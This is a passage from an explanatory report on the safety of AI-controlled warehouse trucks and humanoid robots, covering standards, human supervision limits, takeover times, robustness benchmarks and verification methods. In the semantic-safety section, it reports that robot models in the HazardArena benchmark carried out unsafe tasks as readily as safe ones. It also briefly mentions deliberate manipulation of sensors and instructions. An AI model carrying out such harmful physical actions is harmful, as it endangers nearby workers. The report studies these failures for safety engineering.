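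The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

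The project had a working draft in June 2025 and now has a committee draft open for consultation. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The committee draft can still change substantially, so builders cannot yet claim compliance with a finished standard.

China has moved faster, though mainly on performance. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They consist of a general part, parts on perception, decision-making, motion control and manipulation, and a specification for simulated tests. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the figures:

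| Subject | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | 0.5 m/s at most (recommended) |
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | at least 200 per second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | at most 20 ms |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | at least 1 m/s |
| Success in gripping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% |

The newspaper calls 0.5 m/s a safety "red line", but also describes it as a recommended maximum. Most of the other figures are minimum levels of ability for the robot. A robot that fails to grip one object in ten might be good enough for sorting parcels, but it should not be used to pass heavy tools over a colleague's head.

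The speed limit reduces the harm when a robot walks into someone, but does little about falls. A 70 kg humanoid, 1.7 m tall with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, has about 9 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 0.5 m/s. Falling flat releases about 600 joules, nearly 70 times as much, whatever its walking speed. Its joints may absorb some of that, but a person underneath could absorb much of the rest.

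The usual separation distance can also be too short. If this robot could react and brake as quickly as the example truck, the formula from the previous section would give 1.09 m at 0.5 m/s, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. But a robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone well beyond that distance by falling over. The safe distance has to include the area it could fall into, or the robot has to lower itself before anyone enters that area.

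Binding safety rules are at an earlier stage. China's industry ministry invited comments until 9 December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design for humanoids among them. Deployment is going ahead before these standards are in place. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government programme that aims for regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000.

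### Falls and injuries on record

Several humanoid robots fell in front of spectators at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the US military's research agency. Well-documented cases of humanoids injuring bystanders or workers are much harder to find. Video clips of robots lurching or collapsing seldom show what went wrong or whether anyone was hurt, and keyword searches of injury records could easily miss injuries involving humanoids.

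*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most concerned physical safety, including control methods for handling hardware failures and falls. Such research can show how to make a fall less likely or less violent, but it doesn't provide an injury rate. Few injuries have been recorded, but that is weak evidence of safety while few people work within reach of these machines. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), the technology journalist Koetsier expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months.

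### An approved exit for each phase of a task

A machine that is working properly may also have to stop partway through a job. A supervisor might cancel an order, or trucks might lose permission to enter an aisle. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes that engineers define in advance how a robot should end its task when it loses authorisation. He treats loss of authorisation separately from faults and hazards because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Stopping halfway through a physical action can create a new danger, so the right way to end the task depends on how far the action has gone.

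For the example truck, the list of approved exits might look like this:

| Phase when authorisation ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Driving along an aisle | Brake and stay there |
| Placing a pallet that is halfway into a rack | Finish placing it, withdraw and lower the forks, then stop |
| Crossing the railway track | Clear the track, then stop |
| Stationary after hitting someone | Stay still until a person has checked around and under the truck |

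Some of this work may already be done. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they lose power, and the standards PackML and ISA-88, which define operating states for packaging machines and batch processes. He advises companies to check whether these cover every phase. They should also record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

The Cruise crash shows a weakness in this proposal, which is that a machine can choose the wrong exit if it misidentifies its situation. Cruise's software had different responses for different collisions, and it picked the wrong one because it had misjudged where the pedestrian was. Where possible, simple sensors, such as a switch that detects raised forks, should identify the phase. Exits that involve movement also need a time limit and must not disable the scanner, because otherwise a truck that is finishing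 placing a pallet could drive into a picker. On the track, where stopping for a picker could put the truck in front of a train, the builder still has to prevent the conflict before the truck enters.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This is a good way to find phases nobody thought of, but it can miss short ones. If the truck spends 4.25 s of a five-minute trip crossing the track, there is about a one in four chance that none of 100 random withdrawals will happen during the crossing. Engineers should therefore also trigger a withdrawal in every phase on the list.

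## Human supervision as a safeguard

A company may give a human supervisor several jobs, including withdrawing a truck's authorisation. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for authorised people to supervise, validate or be able to override every critical decision an AI system makes. Braking for a picker is a critical decision, and the example truck has to make it in a fraction of a second. Whether a supervisor can help depends on her job and on whether she has the time, information, authority and practice to do it.

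### Four roles

| Role | Time | Information | Authority | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | As long as the truck can stand and wait | What the truck is about to do and who is nearby | To refuse, even if pallets arrive late | Seeing enough bad proposals to recognise one |
| Watching and intervening | Less than the time to contact, because the truck also needs time to stop | A live view with almost no delay | To stop the truck without asking anyone | Frequent practice at spotting hazards and stopping |
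| Answering calls for help | Minutes, if the truck is in a safe state while it waits | What happened, and what is around and under the truck | To keep the truck stopped and send someone to look | Diagnosing unusual faults |
| Setting limits beforehand | Days or weeks | Brake tests, injury records and how people use the aisles | To impose a lower speed despite the cost | Experience of hazard analysis and of the site |

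Requiring a supervisor to approve each action works poorly when one person supervises many machines. If ten trucks each enter 20 aisles an hour, she has 18 seconds for each approval and will probably start approving by habit. An aisle may also change after she checks it, which would make her approval out of date.

### Bainbridge's argument

Companies that automate a process usually keep an operator to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), who wrote mainly about process plants, argued that automation makes this job harder.

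Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest ones, which are abnormal situations that nobody could plan for. The operator also loses the everyday work that used to prepare her for these situations, so her manual skill fades, especially her sense of timing. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy handling.

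An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An emergency doesn't leave time for that.

Watching the automation is no easier. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making her keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

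The problem may not become apparent until the first generation of supervisors leaves. A former forklift driver who supervises driverless trucks knows how a loaded truck behaves on a ramp, but her successor may never have driven one. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants that relied on former manual operators. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

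Her argument is compatible with people being a useful safeguard. She thought they could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure, which favours giving them the slower jobs, such as answering calls and setting limits.

### How attention declines

Bainbridge set a limit of about half an hour for watching a display on which very little happens. Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth, whose laboratory experiments in the 1940s began the study of vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth's volunteers missed more targets the longer they watched. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

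In newer studies of working tasks, the decline came earlier. *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026) reviewed 12 studies from fields including nuclear operations, air traffic control and healthcare, and found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory simulations, so it is a less reliable guide to performance on real shifts.

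Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment similar to watching a driverless truck. Sixty licensed drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and their only task was to spot hazards that the car could not detect, such as vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Even in the first ten minutes they got at best about 88% right, and their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive. An earlier 40-minute experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), also found that reactions slowed, and its participants rated the task as demanding and stressful. Such lapses can be fatal. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was not watching the road.

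A human supervisor who catches 88% of hazards could usefully back up a good scanner if she had time to act, but she could not replace it. By the earlier calculation for PL d, the truck's person detection is allowed to miss at most one person in 20 million, while she would miss about one hazard in eight even when fresh.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. Watchers may become worse at telling targets from harmless events, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. They may also stop looking. Klein and Feltmate note early suggestions that reluctance matters most when events are infrequent, as they would be in a quiet aisle. If so, a company could help by making needless stops less disruptive and never blaming anyone for them. Those measures won't help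 if supervisors have stopped looking at the screen, in which case the supervisors need breaks.

### Reaction time and the example truck

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. They measured the time from a warning or visible hazard to the driver's first action, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The mean was 2.72 s, with large differences between conditions:

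| Condition | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| High urgency, such as a collision within 8 s | 2.25 s on average |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s on average |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s on average |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter (few studies) |

Drivers can probably respond faster than the overall mean, because those who have more time tend to use it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some drivers take much longer than average, so designers still can't rely on a mean. The studies it compares recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 s. On average, this leaves drivers about 6 s after their first action, which they need to bring the car under control.

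Suppose a picker steps out 2 m ahead of the example truck and stands still. The truck is travelling at 2 m/s and needs 1.6 m to stop, so it will hit the picker unless it receives a brake command within the first 0.4 m. That gives a supervisor 0.2 s to see the picker, recognise the danger and press the stop button.

| Supervisor's response | Time | Gap needed to avoid contact | Result with a gap of 2 m |
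|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button at an expected signal | about 0.25 s | 2.1 m | Hits her at 0.6 m/s |
| Fastest average in the takeover experiments | 0.69 s | 3.0 m | Hits her at almost 2 m/s |
| Average urgent takeover | 2.25 s | 6.1 m | Hits her at 2 m/s, 1.25 s before the button press |
| Average takeover | 2.72 s | 7.0 m | Hits her at 2 m/s, 1.72 s before the button press |

A supervisor with her finger on a button has less to do than a driver who must find the pedals, but a video link adds delay. Neither difference changes the outcome much, because the brakes take 0.3 s to act, so any response slower than 0.7 s comes too late to reduce the truck's speed at impact.

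Watching and intervening therefore can't protect this picker. Approving the trip can't either, because the supervisor would have done that before she stepped out, and answering a call would come after the injury. The supervisor can protect her only by setting limits beforehand, choosing the truck's speed and the scanner field that triggers an automatic stop. If the scanner triggers the brakes immediately, the truck stops 0.4 m short of her.

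Bainbridge also concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Some designs still leave people too little time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only 0.47 s and 0.56 s before leaving their lane.

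### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

More time doesn't help if people can't work out what is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The automation involved was conventional software, not AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

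*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption. On that basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determined how strict the safety requirements were.

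Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, that fault also shook the captain's control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to decide which problem to deal with first while holding the nose up by force.

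Three crews had to respond to MCAS pushing the nose down. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain cut the electric power to the stabiliser, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again, and the crew landed safely. The next crew faced more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. After that flight crashed, the FAA expanded the emergency procedure and told pilots to leave the power off. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power, but the aircraft was still pulling nose-down. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

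The first crew showed that recovery was possible, but Boeing had no evidence that ordinary crews would recover with all the warnings going off. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that can accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A warehouse could run a similar check by placing a dummy in a truck's path while the supervisor is dealing with fault messages from three other trucks.

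### One person supervising several machines

Driverless fleets save more labour if one person can look after many machines, in practice by answering their calls for help. Suppose that each truck runs by itself for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help. One person could serve at most (27 + 3) / 3 = 10 trucks, and only if each call began just as the last one ended. With five trucks and independent calls, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of the other four also needs help when a truck calls. Trucks therefore have to be in a safe state while they wait.

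Robotaxi companies have worked with higher ratios. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, twenty cars would keep one person busy for 60% of her shift. But a single event can make many cars need help at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent remote staff many requests at once to confirm what to do at junctions. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog delayed its responses and added to congestion. Similarly, a network fault in a warehouse could stop every truck at once.

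Rio Tinto's staff in Perth oversee driverless haul trucks at mines about 1,500 km away. A mine can keep most people out of the trucks' way, so a truck that stops and waits is less likely to endanger anyone than a vehicle that does the same in an aisle shared with people.

None of these examples shows how many injuries remote staff prevent. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. The takeover experiments are also a poor guide to remote supervision because each driver was already sitting in the car they had to take over, whereas a remote supervisor may first have to work out which machine is in trouble and where it is.

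### Staffing, drills and alarms

A company should set its staffing ratio for the busiest period it can foresee, such as the minutes after a network fault, because the average workload doesn't reflect those peaks. It can also limit how long anyone watches a screen. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention.

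Drills can make supervisors faster as well as more skilled. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took control a second faster the second time. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A warehouse could avoid this loss of trust by staging hazards in a simulator. Telling supervisors afterwards which hazards they had missed would give them the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers.

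Alarms should use sound or vibration as well as a light, and indicate what to do first. The NTSB called for systems that make the highest-priority action clear when several alerts occur together. An alarm can also come too early. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm, and they propose adjusting the warning time to the driver and the situation.

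A person can deal with some slowly developing faults if the automation doesn't hide them. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control, and wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes. If the example truck's brakes wear, its learned controller might compensate by braking a little earlier each week, and deliveries would continue as normal. An alarm triggered by the earlier braking could give a mechanic days to replace the brakes before the truck had to stop for a person.

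## Robustness in conditions the training did not cover

A learned controller can fail suddenly even when nothing on the machine has worn out or broken, often because the machine is operating in conditions that the controller's training data did not include. Robustness is how well a learned component keeps performing in such conditions.

### Robustness, accuracy, reliability and safety

A high average accuracy can hide poor robustness. Suppose the example truck's camera network detects 99.95% of people in ordinary light, but only 60% when low sun shines through the dock door. If one encounter in a hundred happens in low sun, the network detects 99.55% of people overall. That average would look good on a data sheet, even though the network misses four in ten people at the dock on a bright winter afternoon.

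The camera is working properly and accurately records the glare, so more reliable hardware wouldn't help. Robustness alone doesn't make a machine safe, since a truck that recognises people in any light can still tip over when turning a corner.

Control engineers use "robust" in a narrower sense, for a controller that keeps a machine stable despite disturbances within assumed bounds, such as a heavier load or slippery ground. Heydari Shahna designed his controllers for heavy machinery to be robust in this sense. This is valuable, but it doesn't help a neural network recognise an unfamiliar jacket in a camera image.

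### ISO 21448 and failures with nothing broken

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as built. It attributes them to two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means the designers did not properly specify what the system should do in some situation, and a performance insufficiency means the system cannot do what they specified. A triggering condition is anything in the surroundings that causes an insufficiency to lead to dangerous behaviour.

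The truck network's weakness in glare is a performance insufficiency, and low sun is the triggering condition. The dragging in the Cruise crash also fits the standard's scheme, because the taxi's software misjudged the pedestrian's position and carried out the response its designers had chosen for a different kind of collision.

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, engineers improve the system or restrict its use, for example by keeping a truck away from the dock when the sun is low. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, and they can never show that they have found them all. The standard does not apply to warehouse trucks, but truck builders can still use its method.

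### How machines end up in unfamiliar conditions

Some cases are too rare to appear in the training data. A picker lying on the floor to reach under a rack might not appear in any of a million warehouse images. Collecting more data in the ordinary way may not help. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted warns that reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. Builders therefore have to stage rare cases or give them extra weight in training.

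Conditions also change after training, which researchers call distribution shift. Dust builds up on a lens, or someone repaints the floor. If the warehouse hands out new winter jackets, the trucks may immediately get worse at detecting people.

The machine itself changes too. If a pallet knocks the truck's camera 5 degrees to one side, the software will place a person 3 m away about 26 cm from where she is. The camera still produces sharp pictures, so a check for a dirty or broken lens would not detect the problem.

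Finally, a controller's own actions can take it into unfamiliar states. Suppose a controller has learned by imitating skilled drivers, who keep to the middle of the aisle. If it steers slightly too far left, it reaches a position that the drivers rarely showed it, where its next command is likely to be worse. Suppose it issues 100 commands on a ten-second trip, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. If it recovers at once from every error, it gives 0.1 bad commands per trip on average. If every command after the first error is also bad, the average is about 4.9, and doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples it. This is the worst case, but Feng and colleagues note that physical motion can amplify such failures before anything corrects them. A common remedy is to let the controller make mistakes in a safe place, have people demonstrate how to recover, and retrain it on those demonstrations.

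### Testing robot models under changed conditions

The most systematic robustness tests use simulated robot arms, not trucks. The standard benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, is LIBERO. It has 40 tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Good models complete well over 90% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score highly by memorising movements.

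*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the conditions of the tasks in seven ways, producing 10,030 variants. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by two models tested in that paper and by a newer one from *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). None of the three models was trained on the variants.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | CogACT2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
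| Nothing (original LIBERO) | 97.1 | 94.2 | 99.4 |
| Camera position | 56.4 | 13.8 | 91.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 6.0 | 93.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 58.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Background | 93.3 | 81.4 | 99.4 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 79.0 | 95.9 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 68.9 | 90.2 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 53.6 | 94.6 |

The 2025 models performed fairly well under changes in lighting, and Fei and colleagues attributed this largely to a second camera on the arm's wrist. When they blacked out the main camera, three models still completed 43% to 67% of tasks.

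The models' tolerance of new wording is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned which movement went with which scene and was largely ignoring the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it blank instructions, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success fell almost to zero, because it tended to carry out the original task.

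When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on air. On a real workbench, the gripper might close on a person's hand and injure it. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In some tests, moving objects or changing the task cut success from over 90% to zero.

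### Whether newer models have closed the gap

On LIBERO-Plus, the best models nearly have. CogACT2 loses about five percentage points between the original tasks and the variants, where OpenVLA-OFT lost more than 27. Progress on the LIBERO-PRO tests is much more uneven:

| What changed | π0.5 (2025) | CogACT2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| Position of the objects | 28.2 | 32.7 |
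| Wording, with the same meaning | 95.5 | 98.9 |
| The task itself | 25.3 | 33.5 |

CogACT2 still fails about two thirds of the time when objects move or the task changes. It scores much better on the layout variants in LIBERO-Plus, which may be partly because some of them only add distracting objects.

Other new models are weaker. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below the 69.6% that OpenVLA-OFT scored a year earlier, and 53.3% at the hardest of five levels. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) performs just as well when the instruction is reworded, but completes only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moves. A buyer therefore can't assume that a recent model is robust, or that a model that handles one change will handle another.

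Two benchmarks from late 2026 add faults that a working machine would develop. One of them, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models in 93,800 simulated runs with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and misleading text in the instruction. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that each completed 95% of undisturbed tasks differed by almost eight percentage points when disturbances were added. Some models did much worse as a fault became more severe. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 60% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur and 2% with strong blur.

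In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 881,500 simulated attempts with nine models, changing only the robot and its setup, for example by shifting a camera, wearing down the gripper pads or miscalibrating the arm. Pooled success was 93.2% on an unchanged robot, 91.4% with the mildest faults, 76.7% with medium ones and 50.9% with the worst. Small everyday drift lowered success only slightly, so regular recalibration could prevent many of these failures.

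The two benchmarks disagree about errors in the reported position of the gripper. Chen and colleagues found that these errors were among the most damaging disturbances, but Cui and colleagues found that they made no difference as long as the arm itself moved correctly. Differences in how the benchmarks introduced the errors may explain the disagreement, but it is still a good reason not to approve a machine based on a single benchmark.

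All four benchmarks run in simulation, and most of these tests change one thing at a time. A real warehouse can have dust, low sun and a bumped camera all at once. When Fei and colleagues combined disturbances, success fell more than expected from their separate effects. The scores also count completed tasks, not injuries. An arm that freezes and an arm that hits someone both count as failures, and an arm that brushes past a person's face still counts as a success if it puts the bottle in the basket.

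### When perception is right and the action is harmful

A robot can recognise everything in front of it and still choose a dangerous action. Suppose a supervisor tells the example truck to clear dock 4, where one pallet covers a hole in the floor. The truck identifies the pallet correctly and lifts it without touching anyone, but leaves an open hole that someone could fall into. The truck's scanner and brakes can't prevent this, because nobody is in its path.

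Researchers call the ability to avoid such actions semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on a Google DeepMind robot model, distinguishes it from low-level physical safety such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind tests it mainly with ASIMOV, which draws on hospital injury reports. In the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two leading models agreed with the reference answers on about 90% of the injury questions.

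Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the test harder. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that come with a physical limit, such as a robot that must not lift more than 20 kg. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well at recognising danger and worse at deciding what to do about it:

| Task | Result |
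|---|---|
| Naming the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Judging how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Pointing only to objects within the robot's limits | limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

In the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when an injury could be prevented were off by 0.75 s on average. At 2 m/s, the example truck covers 1.5 m in that time, almost its whole stopping distance. The smaller, faster models that could run on board a robot generally did worse than the large ones. All the models did better with more time to reason. A robot can take that time when it is choosing its next job, but not when it has to brake.

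These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But answering questions about danger is easier than acting safely. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes a benchmark, HazardArena, that paired safe and unsafe tasks requiring the same movement. The robot models tested carried out both kinds. A robot could use a language model to veto harmful jobs, but the part that moves the arm may be unable to tell them from safe ones.

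People can also cause failures of perception or judgement deliberately, by manipulating what a machine's sensors receive or the instructions it is given.

### Training on more varied data

The most direct remedy is to include the missing conditions in training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar increase for a newer model with a moved camera, from 58.1% to 95.4%.

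The effect can be even larger. In Liang and colleagues' comparison for CogACT2, one model trained only on tidy scenes from another simulator, RoboTwin, succeeded 77.8% of the time in such scenes but 1.9% in scenes with random clutter, lighting and table heights. When trained on both kinds of scene, it succeeded about 92% of the time in each.

This remedy does not guarantee robustness to conditions that nobody thought to include. Cui and colleagues compared a model trained on LIBERO-Plus variations with the same model without that training. The trained model coped better with a moved main camera, but it was no better when the arm was miscalibrated, because training on varied images had not prepared it for a fault that images don't show. For the truck, a builder would have to vary brake wear, load and floor grip as well as lighting and clothing.

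### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A machine can also try to detect conditions its training did not cover. Engineers record the network's internal responses to its training images, and a detector then measures how far the response to each new image is from those recorded. If the distance passes a threshold, the truck slows down or switches to a simpler controller.

The threshold is a compromise. If the camera took ten images a second and the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary image in 1,000, there would be 288 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Requiring three flagged images in a row would remove most of them, but it would delay a genuine alarm by 0.2 s, during which the truck would travel 0.4 m. A false alarm disrupts work less if the truck slows to 1 m/s than if it stops, so slowing is the better response.

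Such a detector offers no general guarantee, because it can classify an image as ordinary even when the network overlooks a person in it. It is most useful for detecting changes that affect the whole picture, such as dust or fog, and for helping engineers decide which conditions to add to the training data.

### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

Many networks output a confidence with each answer. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Networks are often overconfident, and a network that is calibrated on familiar data can be miscalibrated on unfamiliar data.

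Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into a safety margin with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the truck's camera estimates the distance to a person. Engineers take n measurements that they did not use for training and work out how far the camera overestimated the distance in each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

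where α is the share of failures they will accept. With 99 measurements and α = 10%, this is the 90th error. Say it is 0.4 m. When the camera next estimates 3 m, the truck treats the person as 2.6 m away. The true distance will be at least that in at least 90% of cases, however poor the network is. A worse network simply produces a larger margin and a slower truck.

The guarantee has three important limits:

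- **Same conditions:** the new measurement has to come from the same mix of conditions as the 99. If the lens has become dusty since then, the guarantee no longer applies.
- **Averages only:** the 90% covers all encounters together. If 5% of pickers wear reflective jackets, the camera could overestimate the distance to every one of them and still meet the target.
- **Very small failure rates:** the method needs at least 1/α − 1 measurements. Under the earlier calculation for PL d, the truck may miss at most one person in 20 million. A conformal guarantee at that level would take 19,999,999 measurements.

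The guarantee also covers only the people the camera has detected, because the network gives no distance for someone it has missed. Conformal prediction is better suited to decisions that can wait. Kube and colleagues mention robot planners that use such statistical guarantees to decide when to ask for help. If a planner can't narrow an instruction down to one plausible job, it can ask the supervisor which pallet she meant while the truck stands still.

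### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification proves that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a defined range. A very small example shows how. Suppose a network receives the brightness of two image patches, x and y, and calculates

h = max(0, 2x − y)
score = 3h − 1

A positive score means "person". Engineers want to know whether the answer stays the same while x varies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible value of 2x − y is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. So h lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the score lies between 0.5 and 2.3. Since the score is always positive, this proves that the answer is "person" for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, without testing any of them.

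Proofs quickly become more difficult as networks grow. If 2x − y could be either negative or positive, the proof might have to treat the two cases separately. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good tools rule out most of them at once. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, and some of the proofs took more than a day. Tools have improved greatly since then, and the field's annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though the proofs concerned only slight changes to particular images. A proof about CogACT2 would have to deal with 2.4 billion parameters, about 17 times as many, and follow the ten passes in which the model refines each sequence of movements.

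A proof is the strongest guarantee of the four, but it covers only what engineers can state formally. They can specify that no pixel changes by more than 1%, but nobody can write a formula for every image that contains a person, so a proof about pixel changes doesn't cover a person in an unfamiliar jacket. Verification suits small networks with physical inputs much better. If a network on the truck set the brakes from speed and distance alone, engineers could try to prove that it always brakes fully at 2 m/s when the gap is 1.6 m or less. The measured distance would still have to be correct, and the filters described earlier can often enforce the same rule without a proof about the network.

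### Readiness for industrial use

Few robot models come with these protections. In the survey by Kube and colleagues, the best of the 324 models, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria for industrial use. Only 11 models met even one criterion for safety and compliance, and only one met the criterion for reacting to danger in real time. Almost every paper contained something relevant to robustness in changing surroundings, but only 14 models met the criterion for it. The pattern changed little from year to year, and most of the effort went into flexibility, benchmarks and the use of data.

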